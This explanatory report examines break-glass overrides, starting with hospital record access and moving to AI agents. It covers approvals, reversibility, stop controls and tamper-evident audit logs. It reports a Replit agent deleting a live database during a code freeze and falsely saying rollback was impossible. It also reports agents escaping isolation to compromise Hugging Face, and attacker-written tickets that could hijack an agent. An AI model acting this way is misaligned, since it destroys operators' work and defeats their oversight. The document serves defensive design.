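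The second kind is the prescribing alert. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an interaction, an allergy or a high dose, and the doctor can dismiss the warning and continue. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found that doctors often override these alerts. This has raised concerns about patient safety, though a high override rate is alarming only if the alerts deserve attention.

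*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 drug orders between August 2019 and June 2020, or about one for every ten orders. Reviewers checked the medical records for 382 of the alerts, 200 that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors frequently override, because they expected those to be less relevant, so the share of relevant alerts overall is probably higher.

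In a sample like this, a doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than nine times out of ten but would miss all 28 that mattered. The override rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor is doing this or reading every alert and dismissing the irrelevant ones.

Researchers who study alerts get around this problem by having clinicians judge from patients' charts whether each override in a sample was justified. The studies of record access lack such a review. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher and a physician reviewed 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. They rarely disagreed (kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and a third reviewer helped settle the disagreements. The reviewers knew that the sample might include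 doctors who frequently overrode warnings, but not how often any particular doctor had done so.

A similar review of break-glass access would be harder, because a chart contains the patient's condition but not always what a secretary or a visiting doctor needed to know. It would still be possible for many of the Porto overrides, since a reviewer could look up whether the user had ordered the test.

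### What the logs leave out

Break-glass exists to prevent harm to patients, but neither the Norwegian nor the Porto figures measure how much harm it prevented. A log contains the time, the user and perhaps a reason, but not what the doctor learned from the record, whether that changed the treatment, or what would have happened if the system had refused access. Some of the 67 emergency overrides in Central Norway may have saved a life, and so may some of the 54,096 others. To find out, researchers would need to follow the patients, or at least ask the staff soon afterwards how they used the information.

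The logs also don't show how much of the access was misuse. In surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of health-care users said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. Those answers cover all access to records, including access through ordinary permissions, so a hospital that examines only its override log will miss some of the snooping.

Finally, a refusal or a warning can do harm that nobody records. In one of the same surveys, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of being logged had stopped them from reading something they should have read for professional reasons. In another, 5.1% said this had happened to them at least once. In some of the 2,537 withdrawals in Porto, therefore, the doctor may have needed the report but treated the patient without it after seeing the warning.

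## Overrides for AI agents: who may invoke them and what they permit

In the hospitals, a person always invoked the break-the-glass override. In the online shop, the policy blocks an agent from repairing the customer address table at 02:55, and the shop has to decide whether agents may invoke overrides too. It could reserve overrides for its staff, let the agent request one and have a person decide, or let the agent invoke a small override by itself within limits that somebody set in advance.

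### Only people may override

*Sovereign Execution Broker* never gives agents the credentials for its emergency path, so they cannot use the override. The paper's proof that an agent cannot change production systems without a matching certificate depends on this separation, because an agent with the emergency credentials could bypass the certificate checks.

The best argument for this design is that an attacker who takes over the agent completely still can't invoke the emergency override. The emergency path also offers some protection against staff, whom the paper doesn't assume to be trustworthy. The emergency policy has its own limits, and every override raises an alert and leaves a permanent record.

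The ordinary path was tested on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. In nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, the prototype blocked every unauthorised change. One fault cut the broker off from the service that reports revoked permissions, and the broker refused all requests as soon as its five-second local copy expired. An operator would then need the emergency path, but none of the reported tests covers it, so it remains a proposal. The emergency path also depends on the broker to verify the operator's signature, so it fails if the broker itself fails.

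The design is also slow, because an engineer who wakes at 02:55 has to understand the fault before she can sign anything, even though the agent has been studying it for hours.

### The agent asks and a person decides

A request from the agent can save the engineer that work, because the agent has already identified the damaged rows and how to repair them. It needs her to authorize the repair. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* recommend that a blocked agent stop and return a short report with the reason for the block, the current state of the system and a proposed next action that it has prepared but not carried out.

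The weakness is that the engineer may know about the emergency only from the agent's account. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "allow this action?" prompt doesn't show what authority the person is granting. They want the prompt to show the exact operation and its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The sources could be the most useful of these in an emergency. If a request to copy customer data traces back to an email from outside the firm, the engineer has a good reason to refuse it.

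*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, says this software should show its own warning before the agent's words, because a model can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. It also lists the option of letting people use a locked phone to refuse a request but not to approve one.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. In its main results, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) counts every "ask" as an action carried out, assuming that the same agent might grant its own request. This assumption is pessimistic for a company with an engineer on call, but realistic for an agent that runs unattended and has access to the approval button.

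### The agent invokes a small override by itself

Waiting for a person can cost more than a small mistake. Suppose the outage loses the shop £200 a minute and the engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and read the request. The delay would cost £4,000. Suppose the agent could instead undo the most recent configuration change. If that were the wrong fix, the engineer could reapply the change in the morning for at most £150. In this case, it makes sense to let the agent act first.

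An attacker can fake an outage at any time, so the shop has to consider the worst case rather than estimate the risk from the number of real outages. If h is the most harm one use can do before somebody reverses it, and N is the number of uses allowed before a person has to reset the override, the total harm is at most N · h. With one use per incident, and a person confirming that each incident is new, this maximum is £150. Without a limit on uses, a confused agent could undo configuration changes all night.

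This override works like an allow rule, except that each use alerts somebody, goes into the log as an exception and disables the override until a person resets it. Like its nearest hospital equivalent, the emergency permission prepared in advance, it helps only with emergencies that somebody foresaw. If the agent uses the override every week, the shop should find out what keeps breaking.

### How far the clinical analogy holds

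Hospitals allow break-glass access because they can't foresee every need and because refusing access can cause harm. Both reasons apply to AI agents too, but hospitals can let the person making the request decide because clinicians have characteristics that agents lack.

A clinician can lose her licence, and the prospect of having to explain an override restrains her when she is deciding whether to use it. An operator can retrain an agent or switch it off, but there is little reason to expect that prospect to restrain the agent in the same way. Sanctions can still influence the operator, who answers for the agent, and the staff who decide how much an override should permit. They affect how these people design the override, whereas in a hospital they also affect each decision to use one.

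The operator also cannot rely on the agent's own judgement to take the place of fear. The UK AI Security Institute report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that a model frequently carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The report found similar results in models from other companies.

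Agents also work faster than people and in greater numbers. A curious secretary might open a few dozen records in an evening. *The Law of Stop* describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An override that any of 1,200 agents could invoke would need a limit on their combined use, since even a limit of one use per agent would allow 1,200 uses.

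The reason a requester must give would also be less useful to a reviewer. In Porto, the heaviest users repeated one reason so often that the habit was visible. A language model can write a different, plausible reason for every request, so a reviewer would lose even that clue.

The hospital analogy has a reasonable defence where snooping is concerned, but that defence doesn't cover an agent that somebody has deceived. Hospitals don't meet its standard either, since Norwegian staff shared logins and their employers seldom read the logs. An agent has no neighbours to be curious about, and an enforcement point can record everything it does through the approved tools.

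The analogy is weakest on deception. A doctor who hears that a patient has collapsed can look at the patient. An agent may learn of an emergency from a support ticket saying that the database is failing and the backup must be sent to a certain address at once. An attacker could easily write that ticket, and may also have written to the logs the agent might check. An agent with a general power to break the glass would therefore give some of that power to anyone whose text it reads. Only people should have the form of break-glass access in which the requester judges the emergency and states a reason. Agents should have at most a narrow override whose conditions another system verifies.

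### The shop's outage, step by step

Suppose a faulty update has damaged 312 rows in the customer address table, and the checkout crashes whenever it loads one of them. The correct addresses are in last night's backup. No rule lets the agent read the backup, so the shop's policy denies access by default. Rule 3 also forbids the agent to write to personal data.

Before anyone considers an override, the agent should look for a way to manage without one. In full, the condition from Zhou and Zhang introduced earlier is

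π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal g with at least quality q, and the permissions A(π) must again lie within the grant G. The agent might find such a plan. If a production setting switches off saved addresses and is labelled "not personal", Rule 2 already allows the change. Customers would have to type their addresses by hand, but they could buy things again, and repairs to the damaged rows could wait until morning.

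Whether this plan counts depends on q, the minimum acceptable result. If the agent is allowed to decide that only a full repair is good enough, it will find no acceptable plan within its grant and always need an override. The operator should therefore set q beforehand. For example, q could be that customers can place and pay for an order.

Suppose the setting doesn't help, because the warehouse software crashes on the same rows and the first orders leave at 05:00. The agent could now ask to read the backup, find the addresses and write them into the table. A much smaller request would be to run a restore procedure that copies the 312 rows inside the database and reports only how many it copied, so the agent would never see an address. Zhou and Zhang suggest that approval screens explain what additional access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. This would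 help the approver notice if the agent had made the larger request.

Next, something other than the agent has to confirm the emergency. The shop's monitoring system can test whether checkouts fail, and the database can run its own check for damaged rows. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* applies the same principle to medical records, using verified evidence to evaluate emergency requests. However, He and Yu (2026) concede in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, a companion design to the broker, that false evidence can still get through if it is signed by an authorised source that an attacker has compromised.

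An attacker could also cause a real emergency by damaging the rows himself. Every monitor would then correctly report an outage, and he could plant instructions for a "repair" that sends him the backup. The approver therefore has to check the proposed remedy as well as the emergency. In He and Yu's worked example, an agent responding to an outage proposes opening a server's remote-login port to the whole internet, and a security check vetoes the proposal even though the outage is real.

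The engineer on call may not be the right approver. She is responsible for the servers, but Rule 3 protects customers, and someone else may be responsible for their data. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that the company supplying the model cannot know who in an organisation may grant an exception, whether it should expire automatically or what evidence must be kept, so the shop has to write this down itself. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the policy name the role an approver must hold, and that the software send that person a task with a deadline and a review package that nobody can alter. The approver can then allow the action, refuse it, change it or ask for more evidence.

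Suppose the shop's data-protection lead approves the restore at 03:05. Her approval should cover only this procedure, these 312 rows and one attempt. In UT Austin's sample code, an approval contains a digital fingerprint of the exact action, works once and expires after 15 minutes. A cloud provider's own controls may be too coarse to enforce these limits. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* notes, and some services can't restrict the contents of a request. An intermediary then has to hold the credential and check each request against the approval before forwarding it.

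Things may change between approval and execution; for example, a colleague may have repaired the rows at 03:07. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval changes the recorded state instead of starting the action directly, and the system then evaluates the action again under the policy. The shop's enforcement point can do the same and check that the rows are still damaged. It then saves a copy of them, runs the procedure and compares the number of rows restored with the number approved. If anything differs, the agent has to make a new request.

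The override should end when the procedure does, even if some of the 15 minutes remain. The enforcement point cancels the credential and then attempts a write to a dummy customer record under the agent's identity. Rule 3 should block the write. If it succeeds, the exception is still open. The monitoring system, rather than the agent, then confirms that the checkout works, and the record of the override goes to a reviewer.

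### What the shop can undo

The restore needed only one approver because the shop could reverse it. UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them. In that scheme, an agent can read a log or edit a local file automatically. It should notify people when it changes something shared but reversible, such as a draft. An action with consequences outside the system, such as sending an email, needs a person's approval of that exact action. Destructive or irreversible actions require two people or a break-glass procedure.

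This scale ranks reading as the least harmful action, which is right for source code but wrong for a customer backup, because nobody can undo a disclosure. For the shop, a write to the live database is easier to reverse than a read of the backup, even though the write looks like the most dangerous repair.

| Proposed action | Can the shop undo it? | Who may invoke the override |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the last configuration change | Yes, by reapplying it | The agent, once per incident |
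| Restore 312 rows inside the database | Yes, from the saved copy, until a parcel ships | A person, at the agent's request |
| Show the agent the customers' addresses | No | A person, and only if the restore procedure fails |
| Send the backup to an outside repair firm | No | Two people |
| Delete the old table and its backups | No | Two people, after the outage |

The second row shows that an action may be reversible only for a limited time. If the restore puts a wrong address in the table, the engineer can correct it at 04:00, but a van leaves with the parcel at 05:00, and correcting the table after that won't bring the parcel back.

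He and Yu fold reversibility into a single score for each proposed action:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU.

B measures how much of the system the action affects, P the additional privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard the action is to reverse, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers tune by replaying past incidents. Actions with higher scores get stricter review.

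A sum can hide an extreme value. Suppose every weight is 0.2 and each factor runs from 0 to 1. Permanently deleting one customer's record might score 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 for everything else, which gives R = 0.28. Restarting every web server might score 0.9 for B, 0.2 for P, 0.1 for D, 0.1 for I and 0.3 for U, which gives R = 0.32. The restart would get the stricter review even though the shop recovers from it in minutes. He and Yu's design lets a policy impose requirements on a class of action that apply even when the score is low. The shop should set such requirements for anything irreversible.

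The agent shouldn't judge which actions are reversible. UT Austin describes an incident in July 2025 in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent reported that rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. An agent that mistook a permanent deletion for a reversible one would do more damage. The operator should count an action as reversible only if staff have tried reversing it and know how long that takes.

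### When nobody answers

The person who must approve a request, such as the data-protection lead, may be unavailable. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the system denies an unanswered request after a fixed time and records that no individual made the decision. The proposal *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether a timeout ends the request or puts it on hold. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* rules out both automatic approvals and automatic denials while the software is running, since even an automatic denial makes the decision for the person. The request can stay open, with one reminder.

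None of these treats silence as consent, and UT Austin states that an operator's absence must never become implied permission. This rule can leave a refused request with nobody to appeal to, which is what break-glass access in hospitals was meant to prevent. But if silence counted as approval, an attacker could get an override approved by striking on a public holiday or flooding the approver's phone. When a deputy may answer later, holding the request is better than ending it, as long as the system checks the facts again before acting on a late answer.

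Meanwhile, the agent can use its small override, put up a page that tells customers about the fault, keep copies of the logs and call the next person on the list. If all that fails and the only remaining repair is irreversible, the agent should not attempt it. On some nights this will be the wrong decision, and the shop will lose sales that the repair would have saved. The shop can make this happen less often by naming more approvers and adding reversible measures to the override.

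Staff also need to know how to take over when agents fail. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* uses "break-glass" for this takeover, so its runbooks are instructions for people. Each runbook should contain the steps, the required credentials, primary and backup contacts, and the conditions for returning to automated work. AWS recommends definite triggers, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that nobody loses time debating whether the situation is bad enough.

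According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous failure is storing the runbook in a system that depends on the infrastructure that has failed. AWS advises keeping offline copies, having procedures that more than one or two people can carry out, walking through them every quarter and running a full drill outside production twice a year. This is vendor guidance without measurements, but following it would expose some mundane but serious problems, such as an expired emergency key. The shop's drill should also test what happens when an approver doesn't answer.

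### Stopping should take less authority

Widening an agent's powers needs the right approver, evidence and a time limit. If stopping an agent had the same requirements, it would keep running while people looked for the person allowed to halt it. *The Law of Stop* begins with the red button beside an escalator, which anybody may press without permission or expertise, because the danger is plain and stopping is usually safe. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why outsiders also need some power to stop agents. Hugging Face ended the activity on its systems without knowing where it came from, so it couldn't have asked the operator for consent. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later.

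*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a paper on robots, lets an operator assign these powers separately. Its five authority modes are the four functions described earlier (approval beforehand, interruption, takeover and later review) and a fifth that requires approval only when the system escalates a risky situation.

None of the five modes lets the robot do anything its policy forbids. A warehouse could let everyone on the floor interrupt a robot but reserve approval and takeover for trained supervisors. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports that, in simulated trials, automatic monitoring detected 61.3% of violations while an action was under way. Because it missed more than a third, a person nearby needs a way to intervene, though the simulations don't show how well people would use the modes.

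A stop can also do harm. An escalator that halts suddenly can throw people off their feet, and a robot that freezes may be holding something heavy. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to halt "in a safe state". For the shop's restore, a safe state means either all 312 rows or none, so a stop at row 150 should make the database discard the partial change. An attacker could also use the stop to disable the repair agent every night. The shop can manage this risk by limiting the stop to staff and recording who used it. It should also keep the stop free of side effects. In the impersonation case described earlier, deleting files and transferring privileges should have required far more authority than a pause.

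A stop also has to apply to work in progress. Surapani and colleagues hold that a consent screen at the start of a task isn't enough, because oversight requires that people can revoke permission midway and that an enforcement point can block the next call. A stop also has to cover approval requests that are still open. If the engineer stops the agent at 03:04 and the data-protection lead, who hasn't heard, taps "approve" at 03:05, the repair could start again. To prevent this, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* has a stop withdraw every open request, so the software refuses a late answer.

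Even an easy stop may go unused. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died. The article also examines 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, classified by two language models, and finds no stop in about 80% of them. For agents, the missing element was mostly a technical means of stopping them. Staff therefore need a working stop and practice in using it, and the drills that AWS recommends could test the stop and provide that practice.

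Restarting an agent restores its powers, so it should require more authority than stopping it. The prototype of *AgentCity* (2026), a system for governing groups of agents, can freeze an agent directly but requires approval to unfreeze it. With a similar rule, a night-shift worker at the shop could stop the agent on a suspicion, and the engineer would check for half-finished changes before deciding when it may resume.

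## Auditing overrides

The data-protection lead had a few minutes at 03:05 to decide whether to allow the restore. A reviewer has all of the next day to assess that decision, but only from what the shop's systems recorded that night. An entry that reads "emergency repair, approved" would be little more useful than the full stops that Norwegian hospital staff could enter as a reason.

### What an override record needs

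Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the content behind the request came from. They want a person to be able to trace every consequential action to a human and contest it afterwards, and they find few documented deployments where this works reliably. The record of an override also has to cover the exception itself. For the shop's restore, it could look like this:

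| The record needs | In the shop's restore |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The repair agent, with its version and session |
| For whom | The operations team that runs the agent |
| The rule overridden | Rule 3, and the default denial on the backup |
| The facts relied on | The monitor found the checkout failing, and the database's own check found 312 damaged rows |
| The reason | The warehouse software crashes on the same rows, and orders leave at 05:00 |
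| The approver | The data-protection lead, at 03:05, for one attempt |
| Every action taken | Damaged rows copied, procedure run, 312 rows restored |
| The restoration of the rule | Credential cancelled, and a test write blocked by Rule 3 |

The record should include the value and source of each fact as they were that night, because by morning the checkout works and the damaged rows are gone. The agent supplies only the reason, which the record should mark as the agent's own account. The log should also include refused and unanswered requests, since ten refused requests for the customer backup in one night could be the only sign of an attack. It should omit the addresses themselves, because row numbers are enough to identify what changed.

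Many companies lack records this complete. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents to the same survey said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from a separate report by Palo Alto Networks. Both companies sell security products and benefit from worrying figures, but the 49% reflects what respondents believe about their own systems and could be too high.

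### Why the agent must not write the only copy

Anyone who has misused an override has a motive to edit the record. A common defence is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each fingerprint in the chain covers the new record rᵢ together with the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

If someone alters record 40 in a log of 100, the fingerprints from 40 onwards no longer match. But someone who controls the whole file can recompute all 61. So the shop has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where that person can't change it, for example with another company. The log is then tamper-evident, meaning changes can be detected but not prevented. To stop people from deleting records, the shop also needs storage that blocks deletions until a set date.

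None of this helps if the record was false from the start. A hijacked agent can leave out the call that matters, and even an honest one can misreport what happened. The Replit agent, for example, said a rollback was impossible when it in fact worked. The enforcement point handles every approved call and its result, so it should write the record somewhere the agent cannot reach. The agent can still keep its own notes for a reviewer to compare with that record.

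*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents that covers much of what auditing overrides requires. It intercepts calls to models and tools instead of relying on the agent framework to report them. It saves each run as a folder of files with a list of their hashes. An operator can then seal the folder with a timestamp, an entry in an append-only log, and a signature that identifies the signing key. A separate hash-chained log records policy decisions, approvals and deletions.

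The log of seals uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. Older NovaFabric logs duplicated the last fingerprint when the number of fingerprints was odd, so a log with entries a, b, c had the same root as one with a, b, c, c. In new logs, the root also depends on the number of entries.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges several limits of the system that matter for overrides. Sealing is optional, and nothing checks the fingerprints of an unsealed folder. The agent's process can also write to the folder during the run. Once the run ends, the current release treats the folder as untrusted and removes planted links that could have made the recorder overwrite files elsewhere. A signature added at that point can reveal later changes, but not whether the agent had already altered an ordinary file.

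NovaFabric also "fails open" by default, so if the recorder breaks, the agent keeps running and the software tries to note the gap. That is reasonable for routine reads, but overrides need the stricter rule from Brucker and Petritsch's hospital design, which refuses access if the system can't log it. NovaFabric applies a similar rule to bypasses of its two-person approval, which don't count unless the software has written the audit entry.

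By default, NovaFabric's recorder has no independent witness, and its ledger writes only a local anchor. Co-signing by outside witnesses is experimental, as are the records of human overrides. An operator who controls the whole installation could therefore rewrite its history, and an outsider could not prove it. Timestamps can also be faked, because anyone can create a timestamp authority and sign any time they like, so NovaFabric marks a timestamp as unanchored unless the person checking it has supplied an authority they trust.

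A complete record also creates a privacy problem. NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at every recording level, so the audit archive can duplicate customer data. One experimental feature encrypts each person's data under a separate key and destroys the key when that person is entitled to erasure. The log stays intact, but the person's data becomes unreadable. This works only for runs recorded with the feature on. NovaFabric can also export evidence for several legal regimes, including the EU's AI Act, but these exports are not presented as proof of compliance. The NovaFabric report describes the design but doesn't test it against an attacker.

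### A hundred overrides a day

NovaFabric needs only about two seconds to check a million log entries for tampering. Deciding whether an override was justified takes a person much longer. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, 1% of them need an override, and each review takes ten minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give

10,000 × 0.01 × 10 minutes = 1,000 minutes,

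or nearly 17 hours of reviewing every day, weekends included. That is more than two full-time jobs. Reviewing every case is realistic for the online shop, which might have one override a month, but not for this company.

In a Norwegian master's thesis, Magnussen and Stavik simulated two scenarios under role-based and decision-based access and reached the same conclusion about hospitals. Under the role-based rules, a large hospital could not feasibly audit every override, and checking even a few per cent was a very large job. They expected decision-based access to improve this, and it may have, but Sørlandet still had about 550 overrides per day after introducing it.

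Reviewing a random sample takes less time than reviewing every override. A reviewer can check ten of the day's 100 overrides in under two hours, but a single misuse has only a 10% chance of being in the sample. Sampling is better at finding repeated misuse. If a confused agent has misused 30 of the 100, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 2%. Sampling therefore works fairly well for agents, because many copies of the same agent tend to repeat the same mistake. It works poorly against an attacker who needs only one disclosure, so the company should review every irreversible override and sample the others.

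A random sample of overrides also lets reviewers estimate how many were unjustified, which they can't do if they only pick cases that look suspicious.

Anomaly detection flags overrides that differ from the usual pattern, such as one at an odd hour or on a table the agent has never used. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* tested several methods on simulated hospital logs. The best precision was 0.655, so about a third of that method's alarms were false. Another method found nearly all the abnormal accesses, with a recall of 0.977. Three methods reached a precision of 0.998 when they only had to separate malicious from harmless behaviour.

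Those results come from simulated logs, and precision usually falls when misuse is rare. Suppose three of the company's 3,000 monthly overrides are misuse, and a detector finds all three but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It raises 63 alarms, of which 60 are false. Reviewing 63 cases is far less work than reviewing 3,000. Misuse that looks normal is the greater danger, and an agent's stated reason will seldom help a detector spot it.

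### Clearing what the data can explain

Explanation-based auditing filters out accesses that have an obvious cause. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) observe in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that a hospital's database usually already contains the reason for an access. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table explains why he opened her record.

The software looks for a path that starts with the patient in a log entry, passes through other tables, and ends with the user in that entry. Bob's appointment was with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dave, so a path runs from Bob through the appointment and the department to Dave. "Alice had an appointment with somebody" doesn't explain Dave's access, because nothing connects that appointment to him.

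Each type of path is a template that can explain thousands of accesses. An administrator can write the templates or review ones that the software finds by searching for paths that explain many accesses. The database lacks some links, such as which nurse works with which doctor, so the software also infers groups of people who work together.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on more than 4.5 million accesses at the University of Michigan Health System and could explain over 94% of them. That leaves far fewer accesses to review, but the system collected more than 4 million log records in a single week. If 6% of those stayed unexplained, reviewers would face about 240,000 a week. Their later paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2013), added patients' diagnoses, which could, for instance, connect a cancer patient to an oncologist.

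However, a relationship with a patient doesn't prove that the user needed the access. Dave may have an appointment with Alice and still read psychiatric notes that have nothing to do with it. One template is riskier because it explains an access by the same user's earlier access to the same record. In the trial of warning emails mentioned earlier, employees who received no warning committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as their first. This template would have cleared nearly all of the 326. A hospital that uses it has to make sure that something else explains the first access.

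For the shop, a template could link an override to the damaged table, the table to an incident the monitor reported, and the incident to the approver on duty that night. Reversible overrides that match every link could skip manual review. The agent must not be able to write any of these links, just as it must not be able to write the facts behind a permission.

### Justifying an action afterwards

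In *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle describe a system that makes most of the permission decision after the user has acted. The system checks in advance who the users are and what basic authorisations they have. An auditor may later ask a user to justify an action, and the user must then give a formal proof, based on entries in a protected log, that the policy permitted it.

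In their example, Alice arrives at the hospital ill while her own doctor is off duty. Dr Diana reads and updates her record, and a nurse, Natalie, gives her a medicine called Qurol. Neither has the proper authorisation yet. Half an hour later, when Alice feels better, she formally becomes Diana's patient. At the end of the shift Diana gives Natalie the instruction for the medicine, which Natalie logs as entry B12. Natalie can then prove

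[B12] ⊢ mayGiveDrug(Natalie, Alice, Qurol),

meaning that the statement on the right follows from the entry on the left. The auditor can go on to ask Diana what entitled her to give that instruction.

Dekker and colleagues use one program to find such proofs, which can be hard, and another to check them, which is easy. The checker is short enough for people to inspect by hand. This division would suit agents, since a language model could search for a justification and a small, predictable program could check whether it held. The same records could also be used to answer patients' questions. US law gives patients a right to an account of certain disclosures over the previous six years, and Dekker and colleagues propose using their method to produce it automatically.

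Audit-based control is a poor replacement for advance checks on agents, though. Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent misuse and is therefore unsuitable for military systems. They also require that users can't vanish after an illegal action, and suggest ensuring this with a bail payment or a binding agreement such as an employment contract. An agent can't provide either of these, but its operator can.

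A justified override may also never be authorised after the fact. If Alice had felt better and refused to become Diana's patient, Diana would have had no proof that her override was justified, even if the treatment had been right. The auditor therefore needs some freedom to accept a good reason that the policy's writers did not foresee.

### What a warning changed, and for whom

Finding misuse is of little value unless it makes further misuse less likely. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports the trial that gives the best evidence that it can. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system of a large American academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened records of patients they were not treating. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that they had been identified as opening a record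 without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The researchers later verified that every access was a real violation. The hospital delayed all disciplinary action until the trial ended, so punishment during the trial can't explain the difference, though the employees may still have expected punishment.

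The paper's title calls the trial non-randomised, but according to the text, the hospital selected the warned employees randomly. The description of the statistical test includes a reference to hospitals' Medicaid costs that was apparently left over from another paper. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells privacy monitoring to hospitals. The difference between 4 and 90 is too large for a different statistical test to change the conclusion, but it comes from one hospital over seven months, and the researchers warn that it may not apply elsewhere.

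The email's effect almost certainly doesn't extend to agents. The email worked on people who remembered it and had something to lose. An agent's next session may start without any memory of a warning. Even if the operator adds the warning to the agent's instructions, the agent can lose it, as Yue's agent apparently lost hers.

The people responsible can still face consequences. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Zorz that the organisation that switches an agent on is responsible for what it does, and that within the organisation, the business leader who approved the use should answer for the outcome. He added that under British and Australian financial regulation, a named person is expected to be accountable for what AI does. This is a vendor's view of the law, but it is sensible anyway to name someone with the authority to change the agent's overrides.

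The operator can also restrict the agent's permissions. After the agent misuses a restore, the shop could suspend its right to request that procedure until an engineer has found the cause. The suspension applies to every copy of the agent from the next call, whereas the hospital had to warn its employees one by one. A real emergency may occur during the suspension, so staff need to be able to run the procedure themselves.

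### Using the log to correct the rule

Sometimes the agent and the approver both acted sensibly and the rule was wrong. *Experience-based access management* (2011) describes a continuing process for finding such rules. The process compares the ideal access model, as professional and legal standards define it, with the one the system enforces. A third model, of expected access, uses access logs and other operational information to represent the differences between the two.

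Suppose the shop uses an override to restore damaged rows eleven times in six months. Each time, the monitor confirms the fault, the data-protection lead approves the restore, and a later review finds nothing wrong. The shop should then write an ordinary rule that permits the restore when the monitor confirms the fault and requires only that the lead be notified. She would no longer have to wake up to approve it, and reviewers could spend their time on more unusual cases.

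Frequent overrides alone are a bad reason to change a rule, because a log records bad habits as well as good ones. A policy learned directly from Sørlandet's log might have given secretaries permanent access for "quality assurance", whether or not that was their real reason. The comparison therefore needs an ideal model as well as a log, and somebody has to review at least a sample of the overrides before turning them into permissions.

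Logs can also show where a policy grants too much access. Cotrini, in a thesis on deriving policies from logs, points out that software can find unused permissions and produce tighter policies than people write by hand. Emergency permissions need protection from this kind of removal, because the shop may go three years without using its permission to restore the whole database and then need it urgently.

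Before a new rule takes effect, the shop can test it on the old requests. If the proposed restore rule would have permitted the eleven approved repairs but also two that the data-protection lead refused, it is too broad. If both refused requests involved more than a thousand rows and the approved repairs all involved fewer, a row limit would exclude the refused ones.
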